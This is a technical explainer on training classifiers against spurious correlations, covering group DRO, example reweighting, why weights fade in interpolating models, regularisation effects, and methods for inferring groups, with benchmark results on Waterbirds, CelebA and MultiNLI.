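Take a linear model that predicts $\theta\cdot x$, has more parameters than training examples, and trains on the squared loss. Each gradient step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$.

Every step adds multiples of the training inputs to $\theta$. The weights affect only the size of these multiples, so the difference between $\theta$ and its starting point always lies in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all sums of their multiples.

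Only one interpolating solution can be reached this way. Suppose there were two, and let $d$ be the difference between them. Both differ from the starting point by a vector in the span, so $d$ is in the span too. Both also predict $y_i$ for every $x_i$, so $d\cdot x_i=0$ for every $i$. So $d$ is perpendicular to every vector in the span, including itself, which means $d\cdot d=0$. Then $d=0$, and the two solutions are the same.

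A solution exists if the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. Whenever the training error goes to zero, $\theta$ converges to this solution. Zhai and colleagues prove that the error goes to zero if the step size is small enough and each example's weight converges to a positive value. CVaR gives most examples no weight at any moment, so it may not meet this condition, but it still reaches the same solution if its training error goes to zero.

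For example, take the inputs $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ with labels $1$ and $-1$, and start from zero. Training can only reach parameters of the form

$$a(1,1,0)+b(1,0,1)=(a+b,\;a,\;b).$$

Fitting both labels requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=-1$, so $a=1$, $b=-1$ and $\theta=(0,1,-1)$. Other parameters, such as $(1,0,-2)$, fit equally well. To reach them, training would have to move along $(1,-1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to both inputs.

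The example weights change the path training takes. With a step size of 0.5 and equal weights, the first step leads to $(0,\,0.25,\,-0.25)$, which predicts 0.25 and −0.25. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it leads to $(0.4,\,0.45,\,-0.05)$, which predicts 0.85 and 0.35, nearly right on the first example but with the wrong sign on the second. Both paths end at $(0,1,-1)$, but stopping after one step would give two quite different models.

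Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Average training, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

### Losses that never reach zero

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which approaches zero as confidence in a correct answer increases but never reaches it. The parameters $\theta$ of a linear model that separates the classes therefore grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier. The margin of example $i$ is $y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$, where the label $y_i$ is $1$ or $-1$. The max-margin classifier makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a fixed length.

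This direction does not depend on the weights either. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a weight of three is the same as including it three times, and extra copies do not change the smallest margin. They credit the proof for fixed weights to Xu, Ye and Ruan. Zhai and colleagues extend it to weights that change during training but settle at positive values.

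The shape of the loss also shows how slowly the weights lose their effect. For a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight therefore acts like a fixed reduction in the margin. Group reweighting on Waterbirds gives a waterbird on land 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, which is equivalent to lowering its margin by $\log 62\approx4.1$. A reduction of that size makes almost no difference once margins are in the hundreds. But a margin of 4.1 corresponds to 98% confidence, so a network can classify every training image correctly and still be far from the limit the theorem describes.

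### Wide networks and weak regularisation

To extend the argument to neural networks, Zhai and colleagues use the fact that a very wide network changes little while it learns. Its output stays close to that of a linearised network,

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x)=f^{(0)}(x)+(\theta-\theta^{(0)})\cdot\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x),$$

where $f^{(0)}$ is the network at the start of training. The gradients $\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x)$ act as fixed features, so the argument about spans applies to them. For the squared loss, the outputs of a reweighted network and an average-trained one end up within a distance proportional to $1/\text{width}^{1/4}$ of each other on any input of length at most one. Making the network 16 times as wide halves this bound.

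The theorem assumes a fully connected network with smooth activations, a small step size, and example weights that settle at positive values. The gradients at the training examples must be linearly independent, both networks must start from the same parameters, and training must continue indefinitely.

A penalty on the distance from the starting point makes the solution depend on the weights. But if the penalty is weak enough for the training loss to fall below $\varepsilon$, the outputs still differ from those of average training without a penalty by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the experiment with six digits, the three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of strength 0.1. At strength 10 they reached different solutions, and none fitted the data perfectly.

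There is no such theorem for the logistic loss without a penalty, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation stops being accurate. With a weak penalty, the network gives the same answers as a max-margin linearised network on inputs where the linearised network has a large enough margin.

The most serious objection is that a linearised network's features are fixed, whereas the worry about large networks is that they learn to represent the background and not the bird. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for linearised networks may not transfer to ordinary ones. The theorem applies more directly to training the last layer of an otherwise frozen network, provided that layer has more features than there are training examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies last-layer retraining with fewer features than examples, where the choice of weights can still matter.

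### What strong regularisation changed

Before these proofs, Sagawa and colleagues had compared average training and group DRO at several levels of regularisation. In the standard setting, the networks trained until they fitted almost all the training data. The strong penalty was the usual ℓ2 penalty on ResNet50's parameters multiplied by 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA. Early stopping limited training to a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

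| Dataset | Regularisation | Average training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong ℓ2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

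Under standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, as the interpolation argument predicts. With a strong penalty or early stopping, the networks could no longer fit every training example, so the objective determined which groups had the errors. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% with average training and 97.5% with group DRO. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

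Comparing results within each row exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because regularisation made average training worse on both image datasets. Comparing the best result in each column gives gains of 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

Waterbirds is an exception to the argument. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9% without any extra regularisation, although both networks classified every training image correctly. The paper's text nevertheless reports no improvement in this setting. The choice of test images cannot explain the difference, because it gives a similar figure a standard deviation of only about two points. Variation between training runs might explain it, or the networks might have reached perfect accuracy but not the limit of very large margins, so that the weights still had some influence.

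Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping can help on easy tasks but deny that it is a general solution. They cite large comparisons on real data in which methods of this kind rarely beat training on the average loss. Both groups of researchers agree, however, that a worst-case objective has its full effect only when the network does not fit all of the training data.

### Allowing for the size of each group

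Even a strongly regularised network can do much worse on new examples from a small group than on its training examples. With group DRO and a strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance for this gap to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

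Here $\hat L_g$ is the group's training loss, $n_g$ is its number of training examples, and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. The square root is standard in theoretical limits on overfitting, which shrink with more data.

At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The objective therefore treats the two groups as equally bad when the training loss on these waterbirds is 0.23 lower, so training has to fit them more closely. At $C=4$, the adjustment was too large and helped the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

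With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 2.9 points on Waterbirds and 0.1 points on CelebA. The allowances cannot help a network that interpolates, because its training losses are all zero and the adjusted objective cannot go any lower.

The adjustment also cannot supply information that the training data lack. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* suggests that group DRO is limited because a few minority examples may not represent their group well, especially when the data are complex.

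### Why a larger network can do worse

The argument so far implies that the example weights do not affect the solution an interpolating network reaches, but not that this solution will be bad. In their 2020 study of overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues investigated why it so often is bad by training models of different sizes with group reweighting. For CelebA they varied the width of a small image network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they fitted a logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of a fixed network's features.

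Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing, whereas networks that fitted the training set perfectly misclassified more than 60% in testing. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 features, and models that fitted the training set perfectly all had at least 42.4%.

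The proposed explanation is based on how many examples a network has to memorise. A network that uses the background must memorise every image in which the background conflicts with the bird, while one that uses the bird must memorise every image in which the bird is hard to recognise. If training favours the solution that requires less memorising, the network will learn to use the background whenever there are fewer conflicting images than images with hard-to-recognise birds.

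The two imaginary classifiers for Waterbirds illustrate this. An interpolating network would have fewer misclassified examples to memorise if it used the background (240) than if it used the bird (about 480).

Subsampling changes the comparison between the two classifiers, but reweighting does not, because a network has to memorise an image only once, whatever its weight. With 56 images left in each group, the background classifier is wrong on 112 images and the bird classifier on about 22, so the network has fewer images to memorise if it uses the bird. The theorem of Zhai and colleagues does not apply to subsampling because it compares methods that train on the same examples. Zhai's thesis, *Contextures* (2025), points out that positive weights are essential for this reason. In the example with two inputs, no positive weights can move the solution from $(0,1,-1)$, but deleting the second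 input moves it to $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of the memorising argument for a linear model. Each input has a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise features. The noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so the model can use an example's noise to correct its answer on that example without affecting the others. Each correction adds to the squared length of the parameter vector, and the max-margin classifier is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least one. If the model uses the spurious feature, the squared length can grow with only the number of examples whose spurious feature conflicts with the label. If it uses the core feature but not the spurious one, the squared length must grow with the size of the whole training set, because the core feature is noisy.

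The max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group when there are enough noise features, the spurious feature is precise enough, and at most one example in 2,001 conflicts with that feature. Reweighted training keeps this error below one quarter in a comparable case with no noise features and plenty of data.

Simulations support the explanation. With 3,000 examples, 90% of which matched the spurious correlation, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. A large model did best when the researchers either removed the information from the spurious feature or made the groups equal in size.

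Subsampling also worked on the image datasets. A large network trained on 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on all of it, and their average errors were almost the same. Group reweighting did nearly as well as subsampling in the later comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. But they used worst-group accuracy to choose when to stop training, so their networks did not have to fit every training example.

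The count of memorised images also suggests that a network's size should be harmless when relying on the bird leaves fewer images to memorise than relying on the background. For example, if a pretrained network misread the bird in only 2% of training images, it would have to memorise about 96 images to use the bird, compared with 240 for the background. Better features could therefore remove the problem without changing the objective.

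### Losses designed for interpolation

Wang and colleagues argue that the cause of the weights' disappearance is the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the model. They replace the tail with a power of the margin, so that the loss for a confident correct answer falls like $1/m^{\alpha}$. Gradient descent on a linear model then approaches the direction that solves

$$\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)^{\alpha}}\quad\text{with every margin positive.}$$

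The weights $w_i$ still affect the limit. For two perpendicular inputs of equal length and $\alpha=1$, giving one example eight times the weight of the other makes its margin twice as large as the other's. With the logistic loss, the ratio of the two margins would approach 1.

Because the effect grows only with the cube root of the weight, restoring balance can take a very large weight. For a model with two classes, one $\tau$ times as large as the other, Wang and colleagues prove that weights of about $\tau^3$ on the smaller class (the usual weight is $\tau$) make the test error go to zero as the data grow. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth. In experiments with neural networks on CelebA and an unbalanced set of object photographs, the new loss outperformed reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points of test accuracy.

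Zhai compared the losses on the same six digits, after scaling each model's parameters to length one. With the logistic loss, the average-trained model was about 0.06 away from the reweighted and group DRO models when training stopped. Training stopped because the loss had become too small for the computer to represent, so the models did not quite reach their common limit. With the power-law loss, the distance was above 0.22 and still growing.

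Other losses adjust the network's outputs directly. Adding a constant to each class's output acts like a weight and affects only the path training takes, whereas multiplying the output by a factor changes the final margins. *Thumb on the Scale* credits Kini and colleagues with showing that a loss of this kind works where ordinary weights fail. These results refute the claim that no weighting can influence an interpolating classifier. They give less support to group DRO as people normally use it, with cross-entropy and weights that stop changing once every loss is near zero.

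### Learning rates and whitening

The learning rate, or step size, can also affect which solution training reaches, as weights and losses do. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports experiments on networks that mostly trained to 100% accuracy without an explicit penalty. Those trained with a higher learning rate relied less on spurious features. The effect appeared in several kinds of network, including a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds.

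The proposed mechanism is that a high learning rate implicitly reweights the examples. Early in training, the network relies on the spurious feature and misclassifies the examples that conflict with it. A high learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong on those examples. Suppose that 5% of examples conflict and have margin $-1$, while the rest have margin $1$. The conflicting examples then account for 18% of the total logistic loss. If the outputs are five times as large, they account for more than 97%. The next training steps therefore mostly correct the reliance on the spurious feature.

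In the experiments, the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting examples during training strongly predicted accuracy on data without the correlation. The paper does not fully explain the learning dynamics, but its results show that networks with perfect training accuracy can differ greatly in what they have learned. The theorem for wide networks does not apply to these experiments because it assumes a small step size and features that barely change.

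Holstege, Wouters and colleagues instead change the features before fitting the last layer. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), they show that the max-margin classifier favours directions in which the features vary a lot. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ is the classifier's coefficient once that variance has been scaled to one, the squared length it minimises is

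$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Using a direction with 25 times the variance adds only one twenty-fifth as much. An ℓ2 penalty also favors high-variance directions, which is a drawback of relying on a strong penalty. Whitening removes the correlations between features and gives every direction the same variance, and it requires no group labels.

Whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points compared with leaving them unchanged. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a model may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Whitening assumes that the features with the most variance are the spurious ones. It can also inflate noise when the number of features is close to the number of examples, so the researchers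 adjust the variance estimates.

### A test for current large models

The closest experiment on large language models gave mixed results. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to label messages between patients and clinicians, treating nine kinds of communication as the groups. On the three smallest models, standard group DRO lowered the F1 score (which penalizes both missed and false labels) by an average of 1.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Their own version, which raises the weights only of groups that stay difficult, improved the score at all four sizes.

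Stronger regularisation reduced the validation loss of all nine groups and narrowed the range across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. This agrees with the earlier results on regularisation, but the groups here are the labels themselves rather than combinations of a label and a spurious feature. The training set also had only 1,268 sentences.

A more decisive experiment would fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on data with a known spurious feature, such as the negation words in MultiNLI. Each copy would be trained with average loss, fixed group weights or group DRO. Researchers would train some copies for one or two passes and others until the loss was close to zero in every group, with weak and strong penalties. They would repeat this with several model sizes, learning rates and random seeds, and include a subsampled training set for comparison.

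They would need to measure each group's training loss, worst-group test accuracy, and how often the copies disagree on new examples. If the interpolation argument applies, the copies trained on the full dataset should increasingly agree as their training losses approach zero, whatever their objective, while the subsampled copies remain different. If group DRO kept a clear advantage at near-zero loss, as it did on Waterbirds, the features learned during training would matter more than the linear theory predicts. If one or two passes left the smallest group's loss well above zero, the argument would not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, and the objective could matter even without extra regularisation.

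## How much must be known about the spurious feature?

A developer has to choose how strong to make a penalty and when to stop training. In most experiments so far, researchers chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for the validation examples. They therefore used knowledge of the spurious feature even when testing methods that train without group labels. Researchers disagree about whether pessimistic training can protect against a correlation that nobody has identified, and the answer depends partly on how much of the reported success comes from choosing settings this way.

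### The value of validation labels

Idrissi and colleagues measured this by choosing the settings and stopping points again, using average validation accuracy instead. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the four standard datasets.

| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | no | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
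| Just Train Twice | no | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | no | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | no | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

Average training with group labels only for validation (73.5%) did better than group DRO with group labels only for training (65.6%). Labeling the validation set also takes less work, since CelebA has about 20,000 validation images and 162,770 training images. The comparison is a little artificial, because a developer who had group labels for the training set could hold out some of those examples for validation.

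Average accuracy is a bad way to choose a model when the validation set has the same mix as the training set, because the imaginary background classifier scores higher than the bird classifier. The developer would discard the bird classifier even if training produced it. This would not happen on Waterbirds, whose validation set has balanced backgrounds, so the losses in the table may be smaller than those a developer would see with validation data as skewed as the training data.

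Just Train Twice doesn't use group labels in its two training stages, but Liu and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training the first network and how many times to copy its mistakes. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, the method beat average training by 0.6 points when both had validation labels, but was 3.5 points worse without them. It also has six settings to tune, compared with four for average training, so there are more chances to choose a poor value.

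Group labels in training still have value of their own. *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim) compared methods on eight datasets. Mean worst-group accuracy was 57.6% with average training, 59.9% with CVaR, 61.1% with Just Train Twice and 67.4% with group DRO. Group DRO beat Just Train Twice by 19 points on CelebA but did slightly worse on two collections of object photographs.

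### When the groups do not match the correlation

A developer with only a rough idea of the correlation may define the groups incorrectly. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which such a mistake makes group DRO useless. The version below uses birds and backgrounds, with 100 images in each group.

| | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water |
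|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Group 2 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

In both groups, 75 of the 100 birds match their background, so 75% match in every mixture of the two. Raising the weight of group 1 gives more weight to waterbirds on land, which conflict with the correlation, but also to waterbirds on water, which support it. The background classifier has an error of 25% in both groups. Group DRO therefore has no worse group to upweight, even though this classifier misclassifies every bird on the wrong background.

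The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, group-conditional DRO, lets the opponent change the weights inside each group as well. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $N$ training examples and makes up a share $p(g)$ of the data, the uncertainty set is

$$q(g)\le\frac{p(g)}{\alpha},\qquad \frac1N\le q(x,y\mid g)\le\frac{1}{\beta n_g}.$$

The upper limits work as in CVaR, but they apply both to whole groups and to the examples within each group. In the bird example, the opponent can now emphasise the waterbirds on land in group 1 without emphasising those on water, as long as the waterbirds on land have higher losses.

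The lower limit restrains the opponent most in large groups. The share of a group that can receive the maximum weight is

$$\frac{\beta(N-n_g)}{N-\beta n_g}.$$

At $\beta=0.2$, this is 19% for a group with a twentieth of the data and 11% for a group with half of it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with deliberately mismatched groups on CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, for example, one group had no blond men and the other had no blond women. On about 100,000 tweets, where the task is to detect abuse and the spurious feature is dialect, they tried two mistakes that arise more naturally, grouping by dialect without the label and grouping by automatic clusters of similar tweets. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the correct groups.

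| Data and training groups | Average training | Group DRO | Group-conditional DRO | Group DRO with correct groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, mismatched | 40.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% | 86.1% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 70.8% | 69.7% | 75.3% | 77.9% |
| Tweets, dialect only | 34.3% | 35.2% | 48.4% | 56.0% |
| Tweets, eight clusters | 34.3% | 32.8% | 45.1% | 56.0% |

With the wrong groups, group DRO was about as good as average training. Group-conditional DRO recovered most of the lost worst-group accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI, and more than half of it on the tweets grouped by dialect. It lowered average accuracy from 95.9% to 89.3% on CelebA and from 79.7% to 72.0% on these tweets. Because the opponent finds the conflicting examples by their losses, it could also give more weight to mislabeled examples, as happens with CVaR.

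These experiments test training without knowing the correct groups, but they don't test choosing settings without knowing them. Zhou and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the correct validation groups. They also set $\beta$ lower when the training groups were mismatched, which a developer unaware of the mismatch would have had no reason to do.

### Uncertain group membership

Sometimes the developer knows the spurious feature but not its value for every example. Some Waterbirds photographs show both land and water, and most datasets have no background labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) trains an extra classifier on a small labelled set to predict the spurious feature, and uses its probabilities instead of only the most likely label. If the classifier gives a landbird's background a 70% chance of being water, the image counts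 as 0.7 of a landbird on water and 0.3 of a landbird on land.

Let $Q_{ig}$ be the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and let $\tilde n_g=\sum_i Q_{ig}$ be the expected size of the group. Their method, PG-DRO, minimises

$$\max_g\ \Big\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\Big\}.$$

The last term is the allowance for group size that Sagawa and colleagues introduced. The uncertainty set still contains every mixture of the groups, but the groups now overlap. If the extra classifier gave both backgrounds equal probability for every image, the two groups of landbirds would be identical, and so would the two groups of waterbirds. PG-DRO would then protect only against changes in the proportions of landbirds and waterbirds. Its protection against changes in how birds and backgrounds are paired depends on how well the extra classifier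 recognises backgrounds.

In the main experiments, that classifier was trained on the validation set, and PG-DRO used no group labels for the training set. The table compares PG-DRO's worst-group accuracy with that of group DRO, which had group labels for both sets.

| Dataset | Group DRO | PG-DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| MultiNLI | 77.5% | 78.9% |
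| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.6% |

With group labels on only 5% of the validation set (988 images for CelebA), PG-DRO still reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA. Just Train Twice needs group labels only for model selection, but the same reduction lowered its accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.7% to 76.0%. Its accuracy on CelebA did not fall.

Most of the saving comes from predicting the groups, and keeping the probabilities adds a smaller gain. When Ghosal and Li gave group DRO the same classifier's best guesses instead of its probabilities, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 88.6% on CelebA, which is 3.0 and 1.4 points below PG-DRO. Another version predicted the spurious feature without any labelled examples of it and reached 89.4% and 88.8%. PG-DRO makes a spurious feature much easier to record, but even the version without labelled examples needs someone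 to specify the feature, because the method cannot discover it.

### Groups inferred from the network's features

Discovering the spurious feature from inputs and labels alone requires an assumption. Suppose the lung's appearance gives the right diagnosis in 90% of X-rays and a hospital's marker does so in 95%. We can measure both rates from the data, but we can't tell which will hold at the next hospital. Just Train Twice assumes that a network learns the spurious feature first. Two recent methods make related assumptions about where conflicting examples lie among the network's internal features.

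Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, assume that the spurious feature is the stronger one. Their method, called NSF, works in four steps:

1. Calculate the centre of each class in the features of an ordinarily trained network, and mark the examples that lie closer to the centre of another class. These are the suspected minority.
2. Estimate an unbiased centre for each class by giving its suspected minority and its majority equal weight.
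3. Learn to rescale the features so that every example moves towards the unbiased centre of its class.
4. Fit a new last layer on equal numbers of minority and majority examples.

They prove that the first step separates the groups in a simple model with two classes. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that match the correlation, and let $B$ be the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core one. The step works if

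$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1.$$

The spurious feature has to be only about 5% stronger than the core feature at $\rho=0.95$, as in Waterbirds, but more than twice as strong at $\rho=0.6$. Li and colleagues accept that the method may not suit weaker correlations.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the class centres. It computes a margin for each training example, equal to its similarity to its own class's centre minus its similarity to the other class's centre, and splits the training set at the median margin. It then trains the network with a penalty on differences in loss between the halves. The split makes conflicting examples more common in the low-margin half but does not isolate them. Even a perfect ranking of the Waterbirds images would put all 240 conflicting ones in a half where they made up only 10%. Finally, ProME fits a new last layer to each of several saved versions of the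 network, using validation data with group labels, and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

The table gives worst-group accuracy and the group labels each method used. The figures come from separate papers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | none | 91.1% | 84.3% | 79.5% |
| ProME | validation set, to fit the last layer and select | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
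| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | validation set, to fit the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | training set, and validation set to select | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

ProME averages 87.0% on these datasets, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that used the same labels. But on the two image datasets, it is at most one point better than retraining the last layer of an ordinary network. One of its own experiments also suggests that much of its accuracy comes from the labelled step. Taking the margins from the network in training, instead of from a separate fixed network, raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9%. After both versions got a new last layer, they scored 90.3% and 90.6%, so the inferred groups made almost no difference to the final result.

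NSF is a better test of whether a method can protect against a spurious feature that nobody has named, because Li and colleagues used the network from the end of training instead of choosing a stopping point by group accuracy. NSF beat Just Train Twice by 4.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.2 on CelebA, even though Just Train Twice used more information. Li and colleagues list Just Train Twice as using no validation labels, but Ghosal and Li, who give the same accuracies, correctly list it as using them. NSF and group DRO have the same mean over the four standard datasets (82.0%), but only because of CivilComments. On the other three, group DRO averages 86.0% and NSF 82.8%.

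The Waterbirds result also depends indirectly on knowing the spurious feature, because NSF learns its rescaling from the balanced validation set, which a developer unaware of the correlation would have had no reason to collect. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays without a designated spurious feature, is therefore a better test. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 31.2% with average training to 70.2% with NSF, while average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. Group DRO, which used all the labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.5%. Heatmaps for the ordinary network highlighted medical devices in the X-rays.

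### A reproduction with very few minority examples

Standard benchmarks have dozens or hundreds of minority examples for training and tuning. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* asks how correction methods do with almost none. Its authors, Delzer and Bender, re-implemented five methods and applied them to the same biased image networks, which they had trained from scratch. Two of the methods were group DRO and last-layer retraining. The other three use tools for explaining a network's decisions:

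- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious feature, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction but fine-tunes the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes altered copies of images and asks a teacher to label them.

The five datasets contained images of synthetic squares, smiling faces with an added watermark, blond hair, tissue samples from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles. For all but the follicles, Delzer and Bender limited the data to 800 training and 200 validation images, with only 8 and 2 in the smallest groups. They ran every method except CFKD twice, once with the true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters heatmaps of the network's decisions so that a person can recognise the strategy behind each cluster.

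Explanation-based methods generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining, and CFKD was the most consistent. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so this result does not independently confirm it. SpRAy had trouble with severe imbalance and with complex features such as gender, which a network can infer from many parts of a face. Methods that need group labels are therefore hard to use when nobody can supply the labels by hand.

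The validation sets were too small to choose settings reliably, even with correct labels. Suppose one version of a network classifies 80% of a minority group correctly and another classifies 60% correctly. If they are compared on two random examples from that group, the better version scores higher only 46% of the time. The two tie 39% of the time, and the worse version scores higher 15% of the time. A developer who tries 50 versions will probably keep one that scored well by luck.

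CFKD needs neither group labels nor a name for the spurious feature. It changes each image just enough to reverse the network's prediction, for example by putting water behind a landbird. If the teacher says that the changed image still shows a landbird, CFKD adds it to the training set with that label, which enlarges a rare group. This can work even when the spurious feature is perfectly correlated with the class. The developer can judge progress by tracking how often the teacher agrees that the class has changed.

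The knowledge comes instead from a teacher who can recognise the core feature. With one altered copy of each of 800 training images, the teacher makes 800 judgements per round, which is about as much work as recording 800 backgrounds. The advantage is that the teacher doesn't have to identify the spurious feature, since an expert who can diagnose a disease may not know what else the network could be using. In experiments, a second network without the bias can replace the expert, but a developer who already had such a network would not need to correct the first one.

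### A test on correlations that the designers do not know

Waterbirds, CelebA and the other standard datasets cannot settle the dispute, because everyone who designs a method for them knows the spurious feature. That knowledge can influence the design even if the code uses no group labels. A stronger test would separate the people who build the datasets from those who design the methods. The organisers would choose correlations, keep them secret, and give the training and validation sets the same skew. The designers would submit a complete procedure, including the rules for choosing settings and deciding when to stop. The organisers would score the resulting models on the hidden groups only after receiving the procedure.

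The correlations should vary in strength and complexity, since the methods differ mainly in their assumptions about both. Some datasets should have no spurious feature, or one that is weaker than the core feature, to measure how much the methods harm performance when there is nothing to fix. Li and colleagues ran a similar test by training a network to predict gender on CelebA, with hair colour as the spurious feature. Average training already scored 90.6% on the worst group. NSF raised this to 92.4% but lowered average accuracy from 98.6% to 95.8%.

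The organisers should also record the best model that each procedure produced, as measured on the hidden groups. The gap between that model and the one the procedure selected would show how much performance is lost by selecting without labels. If the selected models reliably beat average training tuned by average accuracy, pessimism can protect against correlations that nobody has named. If only the best models do, the training methods work but developers cannot yet tell when they have worked, and a few hundred validation labels may help more than another training method.

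## What does worst-case training cost, and what does it leave unfixed?

Even a developer who knows the right groups and chooses the settings well has to decide whether higher accuracy on the worst group justifies more errors elsewhere. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points in the 2019 comparison. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows where such losses occur on Waterbirds, using Just Train Twice as the robust method.

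| Group | Average training | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 76.1% | 86.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 76.8% | 87.6% |

The robust model is almost 4 points less accurate on images where the background matches the bird and almost 11 points more accurate where it conflicts. It therefore makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 26% of new images conflict, compared with 5% in the training set. If the share stays at 5%, the robust model is still better when errors on conflicting images are at least seven times as harmful as other errors. That is plausible when diagnosing a collapsed lung, because the patients without a drain are the ones who still need treatment.

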